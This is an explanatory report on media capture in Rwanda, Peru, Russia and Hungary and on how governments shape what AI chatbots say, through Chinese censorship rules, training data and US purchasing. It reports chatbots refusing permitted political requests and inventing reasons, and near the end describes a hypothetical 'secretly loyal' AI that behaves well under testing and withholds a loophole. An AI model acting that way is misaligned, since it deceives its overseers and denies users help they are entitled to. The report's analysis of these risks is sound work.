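Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, challenges the method, arguing that reception is a poor measure of listening. About 34% of households owned a radio, but the signal map shows reception for only about 20% of the population. People carried radios to work on the hillsides, where reception was better, and listened in groups. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

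But if people in villages with poor coverage often heard RTLM anyway, the comparison would probably understate the station's effect. The objection is more serious if the errors follow a pattern. Danning points out that the government had encouraged rural families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, so terrain could have affected both reception and where people lived.

Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. Given two villages, the original statistical model identified the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% of the time without it. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary for the free-speech group that employed him, he argues that a variable which adds nothing to the prediction is unlikely to be a cause. This goes too far, because violence varied enormously between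 villages for other reasons, and a cause that changes it by a tenth may barely improve a prediction.

Danning cites another study, by Hollie Nyseth Brehm, that found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing when it compared whole communes. But commune averages hide the differences between neighbouring villages, which are the most useful evidence. The true figure could well be quite different from 10%. Even if the estimate is right, about 90% of the participation would have happened without the station.

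### What Peru's spy chief paid for television

In Peru in the 1990s, the government paid private broadcasters rather than taking them over. This is a form of media capture, in which a government or private interest controls media that are formally independent. President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran the scheme. He bribed judges, politicians and media owners, demanded signed receipts, and filmed many of the meetings. The tapes gave him proof of the others' guilt. They also protected him from Fujimori, because he could have used them to bring the president down.

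The records cover 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was working to get Fujimori a third term. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido used them to compare how much he paid to undermine each check on the government's power. Most of the bribed politicians received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and judges typically got somewhat less. The typical payment to the owner of a television channel was about a hundred times a politician's. The bribes for one channel were five times the total for all the opposition politicians.

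In one video Montesinos counts out $1.5 million for the vice president of Channel 4. A politician paid $10,000 a month would have needed twelve and a half years to collect that much. Montesinos got close control in return. One station's contract let him direct its daily news programmes, according to Infospigot's blog post about the research, *Monetizing Democracy*.

McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos paid the most to remove it. The prices also reflect what the sellers would accept, and they note that a few thousand dollars a month would not have impressed a rich television owner. But Montesinos could have chosen not to buy television, so he evidently thought it was worth the money.

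The price was also high because channels, unlike politicians, could not replace one another. Montesinos needed a majority in Congress, so if one member asked for too much, he could approach another. Buying most of the television channels would not have been enough, because a single unbribed channel could broadcast what he was doing to the whole country and do him as much damage as all the others together.

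Montesinos had not bought Canal N, a small cable news channel whose subscription few Peruvians could afford. In September 2000 it broadcast a tape, obtained by opposition politicians, that showed him paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Canal N's audience was small, but once it had shown the tape, the larger channels could no longer ignore it and showed it too. Fujimori had won re-election in May, in a vote that many people considered rigged, but his government collapsed, and he fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

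### NTV and the Russian election of 1999

Three of the economists who studied German radio, Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, had earlier measured how much an independent channel can hurt a government in an election. In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, the two main state-controlled channels promoted Unity, a new party that backed the prime minister, Vladimir Putin. The third big channel, NTV, which belonged to the businessman Vladimir Gusinsky, criticized the government and gave the opposition better coverage.

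About three quarters of Russians could receive NTV. It used transmitters that the Soviet state had built for an educational channel, so its reach in 1999 had little to do with the politics of the day. *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011) compared areas that could receive NTV with similar areas that could not, and checked that the two groups had voted alike in 1995, before NTV had spread so widely. NTV reduced Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points, a large loss for a party that won about 23%, and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. It also lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

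Adena and colleagues put the persuasion rate for NTV's message not to vote for Unity, the government party, at 65%, compared with 12% for Fox News. The comparison exaggerates NTV's influence because staying at home counts as being persuaded not to vote for Unity. But Unity was only a few months old and few voters can have had firm opinions about it, so NTV probably influenced them more than a channel would influence people choosing between familiar parties.

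NTV was independent of the government but not neutral, because Gusinsky had his own political allies and business interests. The 8.9 points include the effect of NTV's own slant as well as the effect of accurate news that the state channels left out.

The authorities moved against NTV within weeks of Putin's inauguration as president in 2000. Police arrested Gusinsky that June, and he agreed to sell his media company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, in return for his freedom. He later disowned the agreement. Gazprom had guaranteed large loans to Gusinsky's company, and in April 2001 it used the debt to replace NTV's managers. The government called this a commercial dispute. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the authorities had used Gusinsky's detention to pressure him into selling. Many of NTV's journalists moved to a smaller channel, TV-6, which went off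 the air in January 2002 after a court ordered its liquidation.

The 1999 result suggests what the government stood to gain from the takeover, but it cannot show how many votes the takeover won afterwards. Putin was already popular by 2001, and the economy was growing. Russian governments have since had sole control of national television when they needed it most. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) cites research on how broadcasters prepared the public for the invasion of Ukraine before February 2022, and then made the war seem a normal part of life.

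### How Orbán's allies came to own the news

After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament in 2010, parliament passed new media laws and filled all five seats on the Media Council, which awards broadcasting licences, with Fidesz's nominees. The state broadcaster followed the government's line. In 2022 it gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes to speak during the entire election campaign. Unlike Berlusconi, who owned television channels before he entered politics, Orbán owned none, and his governments rarely had to ban anything.

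The government relied mainly on advertising to influence private media. The state and its companies were among the country's biggest advertisers, and they spent heavily with friendly outlets and little with critical ones. A critical newspaper would lose money, and its owner would look for a buyer. In 2015 the film producer Andy Vajna, a government commissioner, bought TV2, one of the two largest commercial channels, with help from a state bank. In October 2016 the owner of *Népszabadság*, the leading opposition newspaper, suspended it without warning. Within weeks he sold its publisher to a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán's from his home village.

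In November 2018 pro-government owners in Hungary donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. The government declared the merger of strategic national importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority. Mérték Media Monitor, a watchdog, estimated in 2019 that Fidesz, the ruling party, could influence the funding of nearly 80% of the market for political news. Klubrádió, a Budapest station critical of the government, lost its frequency in 2021 after the Media Council refused to renew its licence over late paperwork and other minor breaches, but it continued online.

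In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (2021), the economists Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs studied Hungarian outlets whose ties to the government suddenly changed. They found that state advertising moved sharply towards connected outlets, and that those outlets reported less on government corruption. The advertising was probably a reward rather than a response to audience size, because audiences do not change that fast. The study does not show how many votes the arrangement won.

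### The election of April 2026

Orbán won three more elections after 2010, then lost in April 2026 to Péter Magyar's party, Tisza. Magyar had belonged to the governing elite, and his former wife had been Orbán's justice minister. His rise began with a scandal that pro-government media could not contain. In February 2024 the independent website 444 reported that the president had pardoned a man who had helped cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. The president resigned, and Magyar then broke with the government in an interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel. The interview got well over a million views in a country of fewer than ten million people.

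Captured media attacked him for the next two years. He reached voters through Facebook and by touring small towns, including some where people otherwise heard mostly pro-government news. Broadcasters also could not hide the state of the economy from voters. Annual inflation had passed 25% in early 2023, and the economy had barely grown since.

Orbán's defeat in 2026 shows that control of most news media does not guarantee victory. It is weaker evidence of how much that control helped him, since nobody knows how he would have done without it, then or in the elections he won. His control was also incomplete. Hungary left the internet open, did not imprison journalists for their reporting, and still had RTL, a foreign-owned commercial channel with a large audience. A government willing to suppress these might have contained the pardon scandal.

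### Silence without an order

Talgatova divides information control into suppressing what a government dislikes and producing what it wants people to hear, and observes that media capture does both. The two are hard to separate. In Hungary, for example, the same state advertising payment supports a newspaper that praises the government and gives its editor a reason to drop a corruption story.

Media companies can also censor themselves when nobody has paid or threatened them. Talgatova cites research on Russia in which private media firms were more likely to remove advertisements that criticised the government or called on people to mobilise, although officials had not told them to. This leaves no instruction for a journalist or a court to find. Audiences are also less likely to notice an omission than a message. A listener in a German town could reject an antisemitic broadcast, but Peruvians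 could not object to a report that their channels had never shown.

German radio in 1930 gives some idea of how much a government can gain by keeping a party off the air. Broadcasts that year excluded the Nazis and took the government's side in the news. They lowered the Nazi vote by an estimated 4.1 points, more than Nazi radio added in 1933, but the study cannot separate the effect of the exclusion from that of the pro-government news. The Nazis still rose from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 18.2% in 1930 through rallies, posters and their own newspapers, during an economic collapse.

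### When people can hear the other side

Access to an independent broadcaster does not always threaten a government. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but Danning cites a study that found no link between access to it and protests against the regime. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could receive it were more satisfied with their government, apparently because they watched it mainly for entertainment. By contrast, Danning cites another study that found that receiving BBC broadcasts affected resistance activity in Italy near the end of the Second World War.

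Foreign broadcasts can also have effects their makers would not want. In Croatian villages near the border, people who could receive Serbian radio were more likely to support extreme Croatian nationalists, according to research Danning also cites. The stations were addressing listeners in Serbia, but their signals also reached Croats, who had fought a war against Serb forces in the 1990s.

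## How do governments shape what AI systems say today?

In China, a company needs government approval to offer a chatbot to the public, and it must train the chatbot to withhold forbidden content. Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, and some of the restrictions remain when people download a model and run it abroad. Other governments have less direct influence. State media end up in the text that models learn from, the United States sets political conditions on the models it buys, and officials in India and the United States have threatened companies over particular answers.

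### What China requires of a chatbot

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect in August 2023 and still apply. They require chatbot services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prohibit content that, for example, incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms "the nation's image". A company that finds illegal content in its model's answers must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report the problem. Officials can also demand to know where the training data came from and what rules the company gave the people who labelled it.

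Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe China's censorship of chatbots as an extension of the system it already used for social media. Companies do the censoring, and the government can fine or close those that do too little. The government can simply block foreign services, as it began doing with ChatGPT in February 2023.

In China, a company launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must first pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* put the number of filed services at 611 in November 2025. By the end of October 2026, the number had doubled to 1,245, according to the regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local officials had registered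 another 955 apps and features that run on already filed models.

A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has supported this process since November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a company needs a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and a list of at least 500 that it should answer. When testers draw 300 questions from each list, the model must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

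A company therefore cannot comply by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether. An earlier version of these requirements, from 2024, said the permitted questions should cover subjects such as China's political system and history. The model's answers still have to uphold the core values. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, is unsure whether officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

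The regulator also checks services after launch. During a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the company 360 had got better at blocking politically sensitive content. In September 2026, it said that four of the best-known services, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, had tightened their review of training data and answers, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

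### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, seven from 2023 and two from 2025. Many concerned protests that censors had removed from social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, or people and events whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked. When the researchers asked in Chinese, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Share of questions refused |
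|---|---|
| Baichuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| Five American models | 0 to 2.8% |

DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for OpenAI's models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the national system for blocking websites and said the government manages the internet lawfully. Some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes by models that had little training data on the subject, though censorship is one reason the data is scarce.

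Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, to check whether the models avoided these subjects because of the text they learned from rather than any decision by their developers. Models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models were not simply worse at politics. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the 2023 rules took effect, though its academic origins may also explain the difference. These results point to deliberate compliance, but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the refusals.

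In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of a request at a time. When they set the same political activity in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. The models also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. Similarly, censors of Chinese social media often leave criticism of the government online but remove posts that could help people act together.

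The models followed these priorities less precisely than the censors did, and refused some criticism that had nothing to do with organising people. A developer probably has more to fear from one answer that angers the regulator than from several unnecessary refusals, even with the limit on refusing permitted questions.

Chinese models differ a good deal. In a September 2026 test by the German company Aleph Alpha, models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17 to 41% of 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). The rest of the time they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. But when GLM-5.3 Flash was asked whether China violates human rights in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), it replied "Yes" and began listing the evidence. GLM comes from the company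 behind ChatGLM, so evidently either the rules leave developers some room or some developers go beyond what the rules allow.

### Running a Chinese model abroad

Whether a chatbot's censorship survives outside China depends on where the developer put it. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's own app watched it write answers on sensitive subjects and then erase them. A separate filter on the company's servers can do this, and that filter isn't included when someone downloads the model. Refusals that the model learned in post-training are part of its files, so every copy has them.

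Liu and colleagues found that even open-weight Chinese models refused requests about China more often than other requests. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Alibaba's freely available Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square" and does not accept references to Winnie the Pooh, whom Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping.

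People with the right skills can remove much of this censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 examples so that it would answer questions the original avoided. In October 2026 another company, Interpretic AI, measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and released a version without it, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). Interpretic publishes modified models, so it has an interest in finding faults in the originals, and by 1 November no outsider seemed to have repeated its measurements.

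A company can't remove censorship it doesn't know about, and a model can refuse questions on unexpected topics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. A travel company that built its chatbot on the model might never learn why some customers got no answer.

The 2023 rules cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they do not themselves require a Chinese developer to censor a model it offers only abroad. Developers may still censor such a model, because making a second version costs money and some uncensored answers would embarrass them at home.

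### When other companies' chatbots refuse

Chatbots from outside China also say less about some rulers. Timoneda notes that Urman and Makhortykh (2025) found that Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. It refused in Russian even when Google's own search engine provided the information.

Nobody has shown that the Russian government asked for this, and Google did not offer the chatbot in Russia, though the chatbot's behavior looks like obedience to the Kremlin. A filter meant to prevent errors about the war in Ukraine could have had the same effect if Google had made it stricter in Russian. Whatever the cause, Russian speakers who had left Russia to escape state media could get less information from the chatbot than English speakers could.

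In other models, differences in refusal rates between languages are hard to explain by the demands of any one government. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian, as one might expect. But Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, while Qwen, DeepSeek and a model from the French developer Mistral refused most often in Arabic. The refusals include some responses in which the model only said it did not know the politician it was asked about.

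The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about posts, asked the models for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it. The testers were in Australia and the models ran mostly on American servers, so the restrictive laws did not apply to the requests.

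Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer criticising the king. Other models refused to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping, saying they had a rule against criticising named leaders, but wrote the flyer when the leader was Donald Trump or King Charles. Chatbots often invent reasons for their behaviour, so these explanations are weak evidence of why the models refused. Developers may, for instance, have trained the models to avoid endangering users, and handing out a protest flyer is more dangerous in Riyadh than in London. But a protester in Riyadh who has already decided to take that risk still gets less help than one in London would.

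### State media in the training data

A government can also affect what a chatbot says without the company's cooperation, or even without trying. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how articles written or selected by the Chinese state end up in the text that foreign companies use to train their models.

The researchers started with about 730,000 such articles. Some came from newspapers that had printed a script from the central government, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched a large public collection of web text for documents that shared long passages with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political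 institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that commercial models had been trained on state media. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

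To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on the scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The original model answered in Chinese that China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles it answered that China was a democracy. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the weakest.

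Commercial models showed a similar lean. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The team later got similar results with newer models.

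No single part of this evidence is conclusive. People who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write in English, even without state media. The Llama experiment shows that scripted news itself affects a model's answers, but it added the articles after the main training, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely that resembles what they do. The combined results make it likely that state media are already biasing some answers, but they don't show how much those answers change what readers believe.

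Such text is difficult for developers to remove. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages filtered out Russian state propaganda by subject as well as by website. They argue that Russian law has made it so risky to disagree with the state on subjects such as gay rights that Russian web text on those subjects no longer reflects what people think. Filtering by subject gives developers another way to slant a model, because they have to decide which views count as propaganda.

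### The Pravda network

Russia may be trying to influence what chatbots say. A network called Pravda, Russian for "truth", consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios. Few people read them, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people.

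A month later NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers.

A later test found a much smaller problem. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from computers in Manchester and Bern. According to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025), 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% mentioned websites linked to it. The article also describes a quick check of two stories from NewsGuard's report, one that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Trump and another that President Zelensky had banned Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot called both false, though their developers may have fixed those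 answers after the report came out.

The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. NewsGuard chose stories that the network had already pushed. In the later test, chatbots cited pro-Kremlin sites mostly when a question had received little coverage elsewhere. Alyukov and colleagues call this gap a data void and think it, rather than successful manipulation, probably explains the references. Riddle argues that the findings are compatible, and adds that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its method.

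There is little evidence that the Pravda network has changed what chatbots say about the war in general, which thousands of news organisations cover. It has a better chance of influencing what they say about an invented story involving an obscure official or a small town, because no one else has written about it. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page may have found it in a web search, so the citation does not show that the network has influenced the model's training. If search is the problem, the developer could fix it by blocking the sites.

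### The American order against "woke AI"

The US government is a large customer for AI, and President Trump has used its purchasing to influence how models answer. His July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", meaning accurate and open about uncertainty. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these rules, the company may have to pay to have the model removed. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and cites Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers. It does not restrict what companies sell to other customers.

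The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. Companies mainly have to supply documents, such as a description of the model and its usage policy, and give users a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including details of post-training and the results of bias tests. The instructions set no pass mark, unlike the Chinese standard.

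Grok was an early test of how strictly the government would apply the order. In August 2025 consumer groups asked the budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that its record meant it could not meet the order's standard. In September the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer it to every federal agency for 42 cents per agency. The purchase does not prove favouritism, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similar deals and the business version of Grok had looked fairly neutral in the New York Times's tests. But the order did not stop the government from buying a chatbot whose developer had repeatedly given it political instructions.

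Supporters can reasonably argue that a buyer is entitled to specify what it wants. An official who asks for a summary of research on policing should not get one with a hidden slant. The order also at least makes companies hand over information they usually keep to themselves.

Critics object that the order takes a side by treating one set of political views as dogma, and that there is no agreed way to measure neutrality. A company that is unsure what the government will accept has a reason to avoid answers that might annoy the president. Companies also tend to train one model for all their customers, so a change made for federal agencies could reach everyone, although writing a separate system prompt for agencies would take little work. American courts generally let the government set terms for what it pays for, but don't let it use its money to control what a company says elsewhere.

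It is hard to tell whether the order has changed any model. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test asks each of about 500 questions with five different slants, and Anthropic's asks for opposing positions on the same issues. The timing suggests the order may have played a part, but both companies also need to keep customers of every political persuasion. Neither test varies what the chatbot knows about the user, so neither would detect the kind of difference Timoneda found between answers to liberals and conservatives.

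Officials can also pressure a company without buying anything. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump worst among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested the companies might have broken consumer protection law.

In February 2024 an Indian minister said Gemini had broken the law by telling a user that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. The government then told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped the demand two weeks later. In March, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about India's election. Google was doing the same in other countries that were about to vote, so the minister's accusation may not have affected its decision.

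### Governments that only use the tools

A government that uses ChatGPT to write propaganda does not control ChatGPT. It can publish more articles or make better fakes, but other users still get the same answers, and OpenAI can close the government's account.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had closed accounts used by Russian and Iranian operators. The Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of their claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists, but the AI-written comments they posted on social media attracted little attention. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and operators who use an open-weight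 model don't need an account that a company could close.

Political leaders also use AI in their own countries. For *Generative AI, propaganda, and digital authoritarianism* (2026), Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley conducted 93 interviews in Bolivia, Hungary, India, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkey, and found that local politics, money and social conditions shaped the use of AI for propaganda more than the technology's abilities did. Politicians and their allies mostly added AI to methods they already had, such as automated accounts, cloned voices and cheapfakes (crude forgeries made with ordinary editing software).

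Articles written with a chatbot and published online under an invented journalist's name can affect what chatbots later tell other people. A model may find the articles in a search or learn from them in training, especially if nobody else has written about the subject.

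## Could control over information become lasting political power?

Someone who could steer a widely used chatbot might plausibly tip a close election. Keeping a government in office for years would take far more, and permanent rule would require AI systems that replace soldiers and officials as well as persuade voters. Several researchers think even that is possible. Their argument has five steps:

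1. Many people come to rely on a few information-access systems.
2. Whoever controls such a system can steer its users' beliefs.
3. The steering goes unnoticed, or nobody punishes it.
4. It changes who holds office, or what the public is willing to resist.
5. The winners protect the controller.

The last step could make an advantage permanent. A government that owed its election to a chatbot company could hold back the company's competitors, and still more people would then rely on that company. Experiments partly support the second step, since chatbots are persuasive when they argue openly but changed opinions very little when they slipped a political argument into everyday conversations.

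### Do people rely on a few systems?

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes two ways AI could leave people with only a few trusted sources. In the first, only a few companies and governments can afford the best systems, and they use them to spread their own account of events. In the second, everyone has capable AI, false stories multiply, and people trust a handful of authorities instead of judging for themselves. The paper also describes a hypothetical fact-checking AI that corrects most misconceptions but gives false answers about, say, one country's human rights abuses. Its accuracy on everything else would make those answers easier to believe.

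Chatbot users rely on a few companies, but estimates of how much they rely on ChatGPT vary widely. The table combines estimates from Comscore, Sensor Tower (reported in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude*, 2026) and Graphite (reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

| Estimate | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
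|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower, June 2026 | active users | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Comscore, June 2026 | American prompts | 50% | 30% | – |
| Graphite, September 2026 | website and app sessions | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

Sensor Tower seems to have added up the services' user numbers (1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini), which counts anyone who uses both twice. If so, ChatGPT reaches more than 46.4% of the people who use any of these assistants. Its users also seem to open it far more often. Dividing Graphite's sessions by Sensor Tower's users gives about 56 sessions a month for the average ChatGPT user and fewer than 12 for the average Gemini user. The two firms measured different months, and Graphite may have missed people who use Gemini inside Google's other products. But whoever controls an assistant and wants to persuade people needs their time more than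 their accounts, and ChatGPT may still be dominant in time spent.

The leading companies are also gaining share from the rest. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* puts the combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at about 85% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Three competing companies are much less dangerous than one, unless they share an interest, such as avoiding regulation.

### How easily users leave

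If a chatbot started promoting its owner's views, its users could switch to another. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used card payments by 174 million American consumers to study how often subscribers switch. Depending on the company, only 20 to 45% of subscribers were still paying a year later. Switching rose when companies released major new models. People cared much more about having some AI service than about which one, and increasingly treated the services as interchangeable. Egan and colleagues expect competition to limit what any company can charge, unless one gets far ahead of the others in quality.

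This is good evidence against a lasting monopoly, but weaker evidence about political steering. Only 2.9% of consumers were paying for one of the four main companies' services in April 2026, and the data leave out free users. Someone who cancels a subscription may keep using the free version, with the same slant. Paying for several services at once has also become less common as the models have improved, so fewer subscribers have a second assistant to compare with the first. The study also measured how users respond to price and quality, which they can see, but a hidden slant gives them no reason to leave.

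Leaving an AI assistant may also become harder. At the start of 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). Someone whose assistant can find a flight booking or an old photograph might keep using it despite some odd answers about politics.

Open-weight models provide another way out. People can run one themselves, though most users never will. A new company can also build a chatbot on one without paying to train a model from scratch, which limits how far an established company can abuse its position before somebody offers an alternative. The new company's chatbot can still inherit a slant from the model, as companies building on Chinese models have found.

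### Power for the suppliers of persuasion

Competition between political campaigns may not protect voters if all the campaigns use the same AI model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and they point out that its suppliers could gain power even if every campaign had equal access to it. A supplier decides which positions its model will argue for.

Suppose both sides in a referendum on a wealth tax use the same AI model to answer voters' messages. If its developer has trained it to argue fluently against the tax but hedge when arguing in favor, the "yes" campaign is paying for weaker arguments and may not know it. The developer could then influence the vote without contacting any voters.

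Persuasive AI could also spread power more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that small charities could afford advocacy that only rich organisations can buy now, and that voters might learn from the information these systems provide. Whether voters end up better informed depends on how accurate that information is and what they would otherwise have heard. Political advertising is often misleading too, so a chatbot that makes some errors could still be an improvement.

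### Steering in secret

Grok's record suggests that people soon notice a crude political instruction but might miss a narrow one. Control over information may not depend on secrecy, however. Musk publicly complained about Grok's answers and his company changed them, yet the US government still bought access to Grok. Most of Sinclair's viewers also kept watching.

The most worrying form of hidden steering is a secret loyalty. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) uses the term for an AI system that, like a spy, appears to serve an institution while secretly working for one person or a small group.

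A secretly loyal system would be harder to catch than a slanted chatbot. If a system prompt instructs a chatbot to criticise wealth taxes, the chatbot will probably do so for an auditor as well as for a voter. A secretly loyal system could behave well whenever it detected signs of a test, and could help whoever it served in ways that nobody had written down. If a parliament's staff used one to analyse bills, it could give excellent advice for years, then deliberately fail to report a loophole in a bill intended to break up its developer.

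Three researchers describe how a chief executive might create AI systems that are secretly loyal to him. In their scenario, he replaces most of his engineers with AI systems that obey him, and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation then does the same to its successors, until loyal systems are working in government and the army.

In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing, because the deception that developers could train into a model was still basic and the work required many technical staff, any of whom might object. They expect it to become easier once AI does most of the development, though detection methods should also improve. This is a forecast. Grok did something much simpler when it looked up its owner's opinions before answering, and an outside programmer spotted it.

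### What one percentage point could do

Suppose 40% of a country's ten million voters use the same assistant, and it moves its users by one percentage point towards one of two candidates. Of the four million users, 40,000 change sides. The favoured candidate's support rises by 0.4 points and the rival's falls by 0.4, so the margin changes by 0.8 points, or 80,000 votes:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters reached × net share of them who switch

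If those 40,000 people stayed at home instead of changing sides, the margin would move by only about half as much.

A change of 0.8 points can decide an election. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than that each. If Donald Trump had won all three, the two men would have tied in the electoral college.

For the assistant to have this effect, several things have to be true:

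- The 40% must actually vote, and use the assistant regularly.
- The one point must be an average across all of them, including those who never mention politics to it.
- It must be a change in votes. Someone whose support for a candidate falls from 80 to 79 on a 100-point scale will still vote the same way.
- The effect must last until election day.
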